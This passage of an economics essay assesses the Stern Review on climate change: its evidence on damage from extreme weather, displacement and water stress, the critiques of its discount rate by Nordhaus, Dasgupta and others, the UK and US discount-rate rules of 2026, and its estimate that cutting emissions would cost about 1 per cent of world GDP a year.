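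The model could not count human extinction, or even a collapse in population, as damage from warming. The Review weighted its welfare totals by a population that followed the same path in every run, whatever the climate did, so warming could reduce people's consumption but not their number. Extinction entered the calculation only through δ, as a reason to give future people slightly less weight.

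## Disputes over the damage evidence

Several critics accused Stern's team of choosing evidence that made the damage look large. The disputed figures come from the Review's chapters on physical harm, such as storms, drought and migration, and from the modelling in Chapter 6.

An error in the chapters on physical harm need not affect the Review's damage estimate of 5 to 20 per cent. Ian Byatt and his co-authors alleged that the team had "ramped up" its total with extreme weather and political instability. Dietz and colleagues replied that nobody had added any such damage. But they also called the physical evidence the core of their case for action and the modelling a supplement to it, so they could hardly excuse a mistake in that evidence on the grounds that it was not in the model.

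### Losses from extreme weather

Stern's team wrote that extreme weather alone could cost 0.5 to 1 per cent of world GDP a year by the middle of the century. Pielke's *Off Target* (2023) reproduces the note that explains the method. Weather losses had averaged about 0.2 per cent of GDP. The lower figure comes from assuming that they grow 2 per cent a year faster than wealth and prices. For the upper figure, this rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent in 2015 and by another point each decade, reaching 6 per cent in 2045. Compounding these rates from 2005 to 2050 gives 0.49 and 1.06 per cent of GDP, which confirms the arithmetic.

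The growth rates have much weaker support. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who studies disaster losses, recognised the source as a paper he had commissioned from Robert Muir-Wood and colleagues for a 2006 workshop. They had adjusted past losses for growing wealth and found a statistically significant rise between 1970 and 2005, but none between 1950 and 2005. Stern's team extrapolated from the rise since 1970 and assumed it would accelerate, without citing a source for the acceleration. Muir-Wood later accused Stern of "going far beyond what was an acceptable extrapolation of the evidence", according to a post by Pielke (2010). Stern's spokesman answered that "Muir-Wood may have been deceived by his own observations", which does not explain where the higher rates came from.

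One table in the Review also overstated US hurricane losses tenfold. Pielke (2007), in *Mistreatment of the economic impacts of extreme events in the Stern Review*, noticed that it listed losses of 1.3 per cent of US GDP after further warming, while the text a few pages earlier gave 0.13 per cent. The Treasury conceded on its website that 0.13 was right and promised an errata page. Pielke (2010), in *What a Tangled Web We Weave*, found that someone had since corrected the table in the archived Review without marking the change. He added that the corrected losses for the United States, Britain and Europe were far below the 1 per cent of GDP that the Review gave for rich countries as a whole.

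Pielke overstated two of his criticisms. He claimed that up to 40 per cent of the Review's projected global cost rested on the Muir-Wood paper, but the team had not added its extreme-weather figures to the modelled total. In *Bad Science, Big Consequences*, he also says that the team seems to have changed a growth rate of 1 per cent to 2 per cent. In the sentence he quotes from Muir-Wood, the year "is significant with a positive coefficient" for losses "at 1%". The 1% reads more naturally as a significance level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a trend less than one time in a hundred, in which case the sentence gives no growth rate.

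His main objection survives both mistakes. Stern's team built a global forecast on one study whose result depended on the starting year.

### Twenty years of losses

*Many Happy Returns* (Rotter, 2026) marked the Review's twentieth anniversary on Watts Up With That?, a website that disputes mainstream climate science. It put weather losses in 2025 at 0.18 per cent of world GDP, compared with 0.41 per cent in Stern's projection.

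Data from Munich Re support the figure for actual losses. Munich Re is a German company that insures other insurers, and it keeps one of the main records of disaster losses. It estimated that natural disasters cost about $224 billion in 2025 and attributed 92 per cent of that to weather. Weather losses were therefore roughly $206 billion, or 0.18 per cent of a world economy of about $117 trillion.

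Critics have attributed several projections to Stern, all higher than the figure his team's own rule gives. The earliest appeared in a 2016 tweet by Pielke, which the pseudonymous blogger Rabett (2016) preserved in *The Credulous Bunny Takes a Look*.

| Year | Projection that critics attributed to Stern (% of world GDP) | Projection from the published rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | more than 0.6 | 0.25 |
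| 2022 | about 0.35 | 0.28–0.30 |
| 2025 | 0.41 | 0.30–0.33 |

If losses had started at 0.25 per cent of GDP in 2005, the figures for 2022 and 2025 would fit the rule's growth rates. But losses would then reach 0.6 to 1.3 per cent of GDP by 2050, and Stern's team published a range of 0.5 to 1 per cent.

Losses in 2025 were therefore a little over half of what the Review projected, rather than well under half. A single year is weak evidence, because one bad hurricane season can greatly increase that year's losses. By Munich Re's figures, weather losses in 2024 were about $298 billion, or 0.27 per cent of world GDP, just below the projected path. Still, Pielke found that losses up to 2022 had exceeded his version of the path only in 2017. From their 2025 level, losses would have to outgrow the world economy by about 4 per cent a year to reach even 0.5 per cent of world GDP by 2050.

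Better flood defences and warnings can explain only part of the shortfall. Stern's team extended a trend in actual losses, which already reflected whatever protection people had been adding since 1970. But losses that stay flat as a share of GDP don't show that the weather has stayed the same, since stronger protection can offset the effect of worsening storms.

### Displacement and water stress

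The Review also warned that rising seas, floods and droughts might permanently displace up to 200 million people by the middle of the century. The number came from Norman Myers, a British environmental scientist, who identified places at risk and projected how many people would live in them. He later admitted that this had required "heroic extrapolations". The Review noted that nobody had rigorously tested the estimate, but others repeated the number without that caveat.

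Myers counted people in danger, many of whom stay where they are, return after a flood or build a wall. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre recorded 45.8 million internal displacements caused by disasters in 2024. Many were short evacuations, and 9.8 million people were still displaced at the end of the year. The World Bank's *Groundswell* report (2021) offers some support for a number as large as Myers's. It projected between 44 million and 216 million internal climate migrants by 2050 in six regions, depending on emissions and development. But its models include people who move gradually as crops and water supplies decline, many of whom would not count as permanently displaced in Myers's sense. His figure remains possible as an upper limit, but it was never a forecast supported by evidence.

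The estimates of water stress had a better scientific basis, though Stern described them loosely. He warned in 2006 that over a billion people would suffer water shortages by the 2080s. The underlying studies, by the hydrologist Nigel Arnell and others, count the people in river basins where water per head is scarce and getting scarcer. Critics objected that such a count ignores adaptation and leaves out everyone whose supply increases. The Review itself reported that 2°C of warming could mean growing shortages for 1–4 billion people and more water for 1–5 billion, mostly in South and East Asia.

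Arnell, Warren and Nicholls (2007), in *Response to The Stern Review*, defended the indicators. They explained that those for food and coastal flooding allow for adaptation, while others show exposure, and so how much adaptation people would need. This is a fair defence of the science, but "suffer" is a stronger word than exposure justifies. The objection that parts of Asia would gain water is weaker than it looks, because much of the extra water would arrive in the wet season, when it is hard to store, and none of it would help a farmer in North Africa. Later estimates are also high. The IPCC's 2022 report estimated that roughly 0.8 to 3 billion people would face water scarcity at 2°C, based on today's population and the effects of climate change alone.

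### Constant vulnerability

The economists Richard Tol and Gary Yohe accepted the climate science but criticized the economics. In *A Review of the Stern Review* (2006), they attributed the high damage estimates to a very low discount rate, double-counting of risk, and the assumption that vulnerability would stay constant for two centuries. They considered the discount rate debatable but called the other two "products of substandard analysis".

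Vulnerability here means how much harm a given change in climate does. It usually falls as countries grow richer, because people can afford irrigation, clinics and sturdier houses. PAGE2002 leaves this out. In the model, India's market economy avoids half the harm in both 2050 and 2200, however much richer Indians become in between.

In response, Dietz and colleagues tested the assumption by letting Africa, Latin America, India and Southeast Asia become as resilient as the European Union in 2100, all at once. The central loss of about 11 per cent fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and they concluded that the assumption mattered little.

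Their test addressed a narrower objection than Tol and Yohe's. It let poor regions' vulnerability fall to Europe's level, but it did not let Europe's own vulnerability fall. It also left non-market damage unchanged, which adaptation reduces equally in every region and which accounts for nearly 6 of the 11 points. If growing wealth halved that damage, for example through better medicine, the total would fall by roughly another 3 points.

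In *The Stern Review: A deconstruction* (2008), Tol and Yohe used a simple model calibrated to reproduce the Review's estimates. They varied time preference, the time horizon, aversion to risk and inequality, and vulnerability one at a time, within ranges they thought reasonable. A single change could cut the damage estimate by as much as 84 per cent, while extending the time horizon and keeping Stern's low discount rate could raise it by 900 per cent. Those two extremes would turn a 5 per cent loss into a loss of 0.8 or 50 per cent. They identified the assumption of constant vulnerability as the most important source of sensitivity.

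The 900 per cent figure is as awkward for the Review as the 84 per cent figure, because it shows how much depended on the decision to stop the growth of damage in 2200. The team had no evidence about the economy of the 23rd century to support that decision. Tol and Yohe nevertheless applauded Stern's team for treating climate change as a problem that economists could study using decision analysis.

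The strongest criticism of the modelled damage is that it assumes constant vulnerability, though nobody knows how large the correction should be. Dietz and colleagues argued with some force that the model may also be too optimistic about adaptation. It assumes that rich regions can prevent 90 per cent of market damage at 6°C of warming as easily as at 2°C, and that each further degree costs less to adapt to than the one before. Adaptation is likely to get harder as warming increases, for example if a coastal city has to be abandoned because raising its sea wall is no longer enough.

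### Risk counted twice

Suppose someone would pay £12 to eliminate a one-in-ten chance of losing £100. The expected loss is £10, and the other £2 reflects dislike of risk. An economist who treats £12 as the expected loss and then adjusts for risk aversion counts the £2 twice.

Tol and Yohe thought Stern's team had counted aversion to the risk of catastrophe twice. They believed that PAGE2002 took its catastrophe losses from Nordhaus and Boyer, who had expressed them as what people would pay to avoid the risk. Those figures would already include risk aversion, and averaging welfare over a thousand runs would add it again.

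Dietz and colleagues denied that the numbers came from Nordhaus and Boyer, and said that Hope had calibrated the model on a wider range of evidence in the IPCC's 2001 report. They added that the model, if anything, included too little risk.

Their reply is convincing on this point, even though they had borrowed the general approach from Nordhaus and Boyer. The catastrophe formula has no term for risk aversion, so double counting could occur only if the modellers had already inflated the loss. Any such error would also be limited, because removing catastrophe altogether lowers the central estimate by 2.9 points, and a premium counted twice would be a fraction of that.

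### The Dual Critique

The broadest attack, *The Stern Review: A Dual Critique*, appeared in the journal *World Economics* at the end of 2006. Carter, de Freitas and colleagues (2006) wrote the half on science. Byatt and nine others, including the former Chancellor Nigel Lawson and the historian Robert Skidelsky, wrote the half on economics. The economist David Henderson had the idea of pairing the two critiques.

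The scientific half disputed that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It suggested that solar changes or natural variation in the oceans might explain much of it, and that the warming showed no sign of accelerating. It pointed out that balloon and satellite records showed warming of only 0.1 to 0.2°C per decade, while the Review emphasised outcomes of 0.3 to 0.6°C.

Simmonds and Steffen (2007), in *Response to 'The Stern Review'*, accused Carter and his colleagues of selective and biased use of the literature. Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, replied that climate models reproduce the warming of the 20th century only when they include human emissions. They also argued that Carter and his colleagues contradicted themselves by complaining that Stern understated the uncertainty while setting aside the possibility of rapid warming. If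 scientists know as little as Carter and his colleagues maintained, very bad outcomes are harder to rule out.

Evidence since then has weakened the scientific half of the critique. The world kept warming, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial average. Climate scientists estimate that human activity warmed the planet by about 0.27°C per decade in the ten years to 2024, close to the bottom of the range that Carter and colleagues had found implausible.

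The economic half of the critique can be judged separately, because most of its points don't depend on doubting the science. Byatt and colleagues argued that Stern's team had neglected adaptation, paid too little attention to observed evidence, and relied on a model whose damage estimates were out of line with other work. Dietz and colleagues responded to the last criticism by plotting damage against temperature for four leading models, before any discounting or adjustment for risk. PAGE2002, the model Stern's team used, was near the middle. This is good evidence that the team didn't select the model for its damage estimates, but weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since the four models drew on the same small literature.

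The Review's high total came mostly from how the team valued the damage. Dietz, Anderson and colleagues applied different valuation methods to the same damage assumptions. Using critics' values for time preference and inequality, and setting every input to its most likely value, they found a loss of 0.6 per cent. Averaging over all the runs raised it to 1.1 per cent. With the Review's own ethical values, the loss was 3.5 per cent with the most likely inputs and 10.9 per cent when averaged over all the runs.

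The Stern Review's use of the A2 scenario pushed its damage estimate up. A2 projects carbon dioxide emissions of about 60 billion tonnes in 2050, and the Review's team admitted that the scenario's population growth looked excessive. Emissions from fossil fuels were about 38 billion tonnes in 2025, and the United Nations Environment Programme expects current policies to lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. A2 now looks too high as a forecast, but it assumed no new climate policies and governments have since adopted many, so the comparison can't show how wrong the scenario was in 2006. The Review also left out factors that would have raised the estimate. Dietz and colleagues estimated that allowing for the growing scarcity of natural goods would have added about 2 percentage points to the loss.

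### Damage estimates since 2024

Newer estimates of yearly damage are mostly higher than the Review's, and they vary even more than the old ones did. PAGE2002, the Review's model, gave an average loss of 2.2 per cent of world GDP in 2100. Lint Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, stay close to the older estimates, with a loss of about 3.1 per cent at 3°C. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, compared world output after unusually hot and cool years and estimated that each degree of warming lowers world GDP by 12 per cent. Timothy Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damages of severe warming*, included the effect on each country's economy of weather elsewhere as well as its own. This raised the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from about 11 per cent to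 about 40 per cent.

The best-known of the new estimates was later retracted. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published it in *Nature* in April 2024, in a paper called *The economic commitment of climate change*. They used records from more than 1,600 regions to project that average incomes by mid-century would be 19 per cent lower than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. A network of central banks built the results into its climate scenarios.

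Other researchers then found that removing faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 per cent. A separate critique showed that the method treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence even though their economies move together, which made the results look more precise than they were. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. After correcting the data and the method, Kotz and his co-authors still found a loss of about 17 per cent by mid-century, but the likely range had widened from 11–29 per cent to 6–31 per cent.

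Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long the effect of a hot year lasts. If a hot year lowers output only until the next harvest, a century of warming costs a few per cent of GDP. If it leaves the economy permanently smaller than it would have been, the losses accumulate and can reach tens of per cent. A few decades of records contain too few independent episodes of global warming and cooling for researchers to tell with confidence which is right.

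## The low discount rate and the case against it

Most of the harm in the Review's calculation falls after 2200, so the result depends heavily on how much weight a planner in 2006 should give that harm. The Review's discount rate was only about 1.4 per cent a year, because it set the pure rate of time preference (δ) at 0.1 per cent and the elasticity of marginal utility (η) at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3 per cent.

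### Stern's reasons

Stern argues for a low δ on ethical grounds. In his view, suffering in 2150 is as bad as the same suffering today, and a government that cares about everyone's welfare has no reason to favour people for being born earlier. Frank Ramsey took the same view in 1928, calling it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments.

Stern accepted only one reason to give future welfare less weight, which is that future people may never exist. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 per cent. A planner who averages over all possible outcomes should therefore give welfare a century from now about 90.5 per cent of its full weight. Stern had in mind disasters that climate policy cannot affect, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. A higher risk of extinction would raise δ.

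| δ (% a year) | Weight on welfare in 50 years (%) | Weight on welfare in 100 years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 61 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 23 |
| 3.0 | 23 | 5 |

On Stern's reasoning, a planner who sets δ at 1.5 per cent must expect a 77 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Economists who use that figure choose it because they believe either that later welfare matters less in itself or that δ should describe how people actually behave, not because they think extinction is that likely.

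The 0.1 per cent value for δ was little more than a guess, and Nordhaus called it "only vaguely justified by extinction estimates". But the team needed δ to be positive, because with logarithmic welfare and δ at zero, a constant percentage loss that lasts forever adds up to infinite harm, however small the percentage.

The case for setting η at 1 was weaker. It is a common choice that keeps the mathematics simple and agrees with some estimates of how people behave. It was also the Treasury's figure. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) breaks this down into 0.5 per cent for δ, 1 per cent for catastrophic risk, and growth of 2 per cent multiplied by an η of 1. The manual lowered the rate for effects more than 30 years away, but Stern still judged climate policy by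 less than half the rate that the Treasury applied to the first 30 years of a road or a hospital.

### Nordhaus and the evidence of markets

Nordhaus objected that Stern could not choose δ and η freely. Nobody can observe either number, but economists can observe the return on capital and the growth of consumption, and the Ramsey equation relates all four. If capital returns 5 per cent and consumption grows by 2 per cent, an η of 1 requires a δ of 3 per cent, and a δ of zero requires an η of 2.5. Stern chose a low value for both, which implies a return on capital far below what investors earn and a rate of saving far above what people choose.

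Nordhaus also denied that Stern's values were the only ethically defensible ones. A society might aim to leave each generation at least as much capital as the last one inherited, counting nature and knowledge as capital. Or it might follow the philosopher John Rawls and do the best it can for the poorest generation. If growth continues, that is the present generation, so it should consume more. By Nordhaus's calculation, consumption per head in the Review's projections would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 in the worst of its headline cases. He did not find it "ethically compelling" to ask people on $7,600 to make sacrifices for people on $81,000.

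To find out how much the discounting mattered, Nordhaus put Stern's values into DICE, his own model of the climate and the economy, and calculated the best carbon price.

| Run of DICE | δ (% a year) | η | Best carbon price in 2005 ($ per ton of carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's usual values | 3, falling to 1 over 300 years | 1 | 17.12 |
| Stern's values | 0.1 | 1 | 159 |
| Low δ, with η set to match market returns | 0.1 | 2.25 | 19.55 |

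Nordhaus ran his model twice, changing only the discounting. With his own discounting, emissions fall by 14 per cent in 2050. With the Review's, they fall by 50 per cent in 2015, and the carbon price is nine times as high. The Review's own carbon price was $311, about twice the price in his second run. Nordhaus could not explain the remaining gap because the two models differ in too many ways.

His third run does not fit his conclusion that the Review's results depend "decisively" on a near-zero δ. It has the same near-zero δ as the second run but produces almost the same price as the first, because its higher η keeps the discount rate for consumption high. Nordhaus's model also follows a single path of steady growth, so a higher η can only give more weight to people today, who are poorer than those who come later. In a model that includes a chance of ruin, a higher η also gives more weight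 to people who would be ruined, as Dietz and colleagues found when they raised it to 3.

### The wrinkle

Nordhaus then tried to show that Stern's values lead to absurd advice. He imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will destroy 0.01 per cent of output every year, forever, starting in 2200. In his draft of December 2006, he wrote that the Review's method would justify a single payment today of 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, or about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle.

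Since welfare is logarithmic, losing a given percentage of consumption does the same harm in any year before discounting, so only δ makes a later loss count for less. With δ at 0.1 per cent, a year two centuries away has a weight of about 0.82, and each later year weighs 0.1 per cent less than the one before. All the years from 2200 onwards therefore weigh as much as 0.82 ÷ 0.001, or roughly 820, present years. Losing 0.01 per cent of consumption every year from 2200 onwards lowers welfare by about 0.082 in log units, as much as a one-off loss of 7.9 per cent of this year's consumption.

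The draft's 15 per cent is almost twice that. A doubled population after 2200 would explain the difference, but Nordhaus did not show his calculation. In the version published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2007, he made the wrinkle ten times larger, at 0.1 per cent, and put the justified payment at 56 per cent of a year's consumption. The calculation above gives the same result, so the published figure is sound and the draft's is too high.

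The corrected figure of nearly 8 per cent, about $3.7 trillion, still looks far too much to pay to fix so slight a problem. With δ at 1.5 per cent, the payment would be about 0.03 per cent.

The wrinkle example seems odd partly because the loss lasts forever. Half of its weight falls after about the year 2890, and nobody has dependable intuitions about a loss that lasts for a thousand years. But this helps Stern less than it might seem to, because his team also assumed that the losses of 2200 would continue forever.

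Nordhaus added that a low δ makes today's decisions very sensitive to events in the far future. A wrinkle that began in 2400 would justify almost as large a payment as one that began in 2200, and a small change in its estimated probability would change the payment by a large sum. He imagined governments starting wars over the balance of power two centuries from now. But a government that gave distant harm its full weight would also have to count the lasting harm of such wars. His concern about forecasts is harder to answer, because a low δ makes policy depend on predictions that nobody can make well.

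### Dasgupta and the saving rate

In *Accounting for well-being*, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) largely accepted Stern's δ but rejected η = 1, which he thought showed a "fairly indifferent attitude" to inequality between people. Stern gave people equal weight regardless of when they live, yet he was willing to ask for large sacrifices for later generations even if they turned out to be much better off.

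Dasgupta illustrated this with an economy in which investment always returns 4 per cent, with no uncertainty. With Stern's values for δ and η, the present generation should save 97.5 per cent of its income. This is because the Ramsey equation gives the best growth rate of consumption as (r − δ)/η, which is (4 − 0.1)/1, or 3.9 per cent. Wealth has to grow just as fast, so people must reinvest £3.90 of every £4 that their wealth earns. British saving at the time was about 15 per cent of GDP, and Dasgupta called 97.5 per cent "patently absurd". The saving rate would fall to 49 per cent with an η of 2, and to about 33 per cent with an η of 3.

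The example exaggerates, because its return never falls however much people save. In a paper for the Australian National University, Kathryn Smith pointed out that the Ramsey model economists normally use for climate policy doesn't behave like this. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, and in the long run the saving rate cannot exceed capital's share of national income. For an economy with a level population, the formula is

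saving rate = α × (g + d) / (δ + ηg + d)

where α is capital's share and d is the yearly rate at which capital wears out. If α is 30 per cent, d is 5 per cent and g is 1.3 per cent, Stern's values give a saving rate of 29.5 per cent. Raising δ to 3 per cent lowers it to about 20 per cent. Smith considered rates of around 30 per cent "at least potentially reasonable".

That answers the charge of absurdity, but Stern's values would still require people to save far more than they do. When Nordhaus used those values in his DICE model, the world's net saving rate nearly doubled and present consumption fell by 14 per cent, or $6 trillion a year.

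Dasgupta concluded that strong, immediate action followed from Stern's ethics more than from any new facts about the climate. But the carbon prices he quoted, which Nordhaus had supplied, show that assumptions about damage also matter a great deal once the discount rate is low. In an earlier version of DICE, the price was about $13 a ton with Nordhaus's values and about $150 with Stern's δ. A slightly more alarming worst case then raised it to $400. Dasgupta also noted that Cline's 1992 study, which used similar ethical values, found benefits only about 1.3 times the costs, even after giving extra weight to the high-damage case.

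A higher η could justify spending either more or less than 1 per cent of GDP, depending on whether the danger of very bad outcomes outweighs the expected growth in incomes. Dasgupta did not claim that it would weaken the case for action, but he objected that Stern's team had not tested its effect before publishing.

### Whether markets can settle an ethical question

Stern and his colleagues replied that market returns cannot be used to determine how much one generation owes another. A return on capital reflects the choices living people make with their own money over their own lives, and people born in 2150 have no part in those choices. Many savers are also impatient because they expect to die, which is no reason for a government to neglect later generations. Dietz and Stern later objected to the common claim that scientists and environmentalists want strong action while economists do not,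 and argued that such action is good economics.

Anyone who takes the discount rate from the market must also choose which return to use. Shares have earned much more than government bonds, largely because they are riskier. Nordhaus's 5 per cent is a return on capital in general and includes some reward for risk. In June 2026, inflation-protected British government bonds with maturities of 20 to 40 years yielded only about 2 per cent a year, according to Freeman and Groom. The choice therefore depends on how risky emissions cuts are as an investment, and Weitzman showed that uncertainty on that point alone could bring the rate for distant damage close to Stern's.

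Nordhaus's best argument works without inferring ethical values from market interest rates. If £100 invested at 5 per cent grows to £13,150 in a century, and £100 spent on emissions cuts prevents £1,000 of damage, our descendants would be better off with the investment, whatever weight we give to their welfare. The argument is sound when both options are available. But that would require someone to set the money aside, every government for a century to leave it alone, and our descendants to be able to buy back what warming had destroyed. No country has such a fund for climate damage, and no amount of money could restore an extinct species or a drowned coastline.

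Stern's side had a problem with consistency too. If governments applied a rate of 1.4 per cent to everything, they would have reason to invest much more in schools, roads and research. Using the low rate for climate policy alone would avoid that conclusion, but Nordhaus thought it more honest and more efficient to set a limit on warming directly than to reach one by adjusting a discount rate.

### Whether early action passes at higher rates

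Stern's team tested its assumptions soon after the Review appeared. Raising δ to 1.5 per cent, with η still at 1, changed the estimated losses as follows:

| Damage estimate | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (baseline climate, market damage and catastrophe) | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Central (baseline climate, all damage) | about 11 | about 3 |
| Highest (high climate, all damage) | 14.4 | 4.2 |

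All three estimates fall by roughly 70 per cent. Doubling η instead reduces the central estimate by almost as much. The critics were therefore right that most of the headline loss came from the Review's values. Stern's defenders could still point out that every estimate in the table exceeds the 1 per cent cost of cutting emissions. The lowest exceeds it only slightly, and that margin may disappear because the cuts would prevent only part of the damage.

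Critics also complained that the losses were mostly speculation about the far future. That complaint is weaker at a higher discount rate, which shrinks the total and the share of it that comes from distant years. Yohe estimates that if δ is 1 per cent, less than a fifth of the total falls after 2200.

Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that the Review's conclusion holds even if one discounts the future much more heavily than the Review did. *Global Climate Change: A Challenge to Policy* (2007) treats the policy as giving up 1 per cent of world output every year so that consumption grows by 1.3 per cent a year to 2200 instead of 1.2 per cent. With η at 2, Arrow calculated that this trade is worth making for any δ below 8.5 per cent, a rate far higher than anyone had proposed.

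The result depends on when the benefits arrive. Arrow's smooth path assumes a difference of 0.1 points in growth from the start, which makes the loss from inaction about 4 per cent by 2050 and 9 per cent by 2100. In the worst of the Review's headline cases, the loss is under 1 per cent in 2050 and 2.9 per cent in 2100, and reaches 13.8 per cent only in 2200. Arrow's path brings most of the damage forward by decades, which makes the case for action look strong even at high discount rates.

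A rough calculation of the break-even δ assumes that losses change linearly between the Review's figures, stay at 13.8 per cent after 2200, and disappear completely if the world pays its 1 per cent. With η at 2, the policy breaks even at a δ of between 1.5 and 2 per cent. With η at 1, it breaks even at about 3 per cent, close to Nordhaus's starting rate. Population growth and risk aversion would raise these figures, and a policy that removed only part of the damage would lower them. Arrow was right that the case doesn't need a δ as low as 0.1 per cent, but his 8.5 per cent is far too high as a break-even rate.

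### Goods that growth cannot replace

The Swedish economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson argued in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008) that Stern's conclusions could stand without his low discount rate, though they had no strong objection to it. A single discount rate treats all consumption as one good, of which future people will have more. They will probably have more cars and computers, but no more coral reefs or glacier-fed rivers, and possibly fewer. As these natural goods become scarcer relative to everything else, people will pay more to keep them.

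In a simple version of their argument, the price of the scarce good relative to other goods rises each year by

(growth of ordinary goods − growth of the scarce good) / σ

where σ measures how easily one can substitute for the other. If ordinary consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the scarce good doesn't grow at all and σ is 0.5, its relative price rises by 4 per cent a year. A planner who discounts at 4 per cent would then value the loss of a reef in 2106 as highly as the loss of the same reef today.

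Sterner and Persson built this effect into DICE and found that it could justify emissions cuts as large as those under a low discount rate. The result depends on two numbers that are hard to measure, σ and the share of people's welfare that comes from such goods. If people find a good park nearly as valuable as a wild forest, σ is high and most of the effect disappears. But evidence on what people pay for natural goods as they grow richer could help to settle the question, which is an advantage over the dispute about δ.

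British officials have accepted a milder form of the principle. Freeman and Groom recommend that planners by default raise the value they assign to what ecosystems provide in line with incomes, and keep such adjustments out of the discount rate.

### Expert opinion and official rates in 2026

Economists now favour lower rates than they did before the Review. Weitzman surveyed more than 2,000 of them for a 2001 paper, and they recommended an average rate of just under 4 per cent for climate projects. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 economists who had published on discounting. The median recommended rate was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. Their most common answer for δ was zero, which is Stern's position or very near it, and the median was 0.5 per cent. The two surveys differed in their questions and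 respondents, and lower interest rates and slower growth must explain part of the change.

The Treasury cut its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in the October 2026 Budget, after commissioning the review by Freeman and Groom. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), and promised to review the rate every five years.

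Freeman and Groom left δ at 0.5 per cent, raised η to 1.25 and lowered expected growth to 1.5 per cent. They then subtracted half a point for the chance of rare economic disasters, which makes saving more valuable. They rounded the result, 1.875 per cent, to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidance and a survey. They added 1 point for the risk of an average public project. For projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic, they recommended subtracting half a point instead, for a rate of 1.5 per cent.

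Both of their rates fall for effects more than 30 years away. The table applies several rules to a loss of £1,000 a century from now:

| Rule | Present value |
|---|---|
| The Review, at 1.4% | £249 |
| Green Book before October 2026 | £51 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | £78 |
| Freeman and Groom, projects that insure society | £339 |
| A flat 2% | £138 |
| A flat 7% | £1.15 |

Freeman and Groom's discount rate for insurance gives a distant loss more weight than Stern did, even though their δ is five times his. They derived the rate from risk, and they cite climate economics as a field that has long used this reasoning. Emissions cuts deserve this lower rate if warming does most harm in futures where people are poor. Simon Dietz, Christian Gollier and Louise Kessler found in *The Climate Beta* (2018) that, over the next century or so, warming is more likely to do most harm in futures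 where people are richer, because faster growth brings both higher incomes and more emissions. The lower rate could still apply to cuts that guard against a climate catastrophe that would itself make people poor.

For effects more than 125 years away, Freeman and Groom advise against using a table of rates, because small errors compound into enormous ones. They also recommend that officials stop repeating their calculations with δ set to zero. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

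American guidance on discount rates has moved in both directions. From 2003, the White House told agencies to calculate costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 per cent. The Biden administration replaced this in 2023 with a rate of 2 per cent, based on returns on government debt. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to bring back the 2003 instructions. Those instructions allow agencies to add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

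## Comparing the cost of action with the cost of inaction

At any discount rate, the case for early cuts also depends on their cost. The Stern Review estimated that keeping greenhouse gases below 550 ppm CO2e would cost about 1 per cent of world GDP a year, compared with losses of 5 to 20 per cent from inaction. The two figures measure different things, and comparing them cannot show how far to cut emissions, even though the gap between them makes the decision look easy.

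### Where the 1 per cent came from

Stern's team reached the figure in two ways. In one, Dennis Anderson, an energy economist at Imperial College London, projected the costs of fossil fuels and of the technologies that could replace them to 2050, allowed for uncertainty in both, and added up the difference. He estimated that the world would have to avoid about 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2050, at an average extra cost of $22 a tonne. That comes to a little over $900 billion, or about 1 per cent of the projected world economy.

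The team also surveyed macroeconomic models, which simulate how firms and households respond when energy prices change. Their estimates also centred on 1 per cent. Stern's slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology give a range of −1 to +3.5 per cent for Anderson's method, and about 3 percentage points either side of the central figure for the models. A negative cost means the world saves money by cutting emissions, for instance because better buildings need less fuel.

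As a quick check on the estimate, Dietz and colleagues noted that primary energy cost most developed economies 3 to 4 per cent of GDP, so a 25 per cent rise in its price would cost them at most 1 per cent. This gives a sense of how large 1 per cent is, but it doesn't show that a 25 per cent rise would be enough. They also said the estimate assumed an early start, a flexible policy covering the whole world, and cuts in every greenhouse gas wherever they were cheapest. If governments delayed, or only a few took part, the cost would be significantly higher. According to Stern's slides, waiting ten years would almost double the rate at which emissions then had to fall.

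Tol and Yohe thought Stern's estimate was too low. They cited a model comparison by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, in which the average cost in 2050 was 2.2 per cent of GDP if only carbon dioxide was cut. A footnote in their paper gives 1.4 per cent when cuts to other gases, such as methane, are also allowed, an approach closer to Stern's proposal. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a median of 1.3 per cent for targets near 550 ppm (reproduced by GreenFacts as *Table SPM-6*). Stern's estimate was a little optimistic by the standards of the time, but not far from other estimates.

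### A yearly cost against a permanent loss

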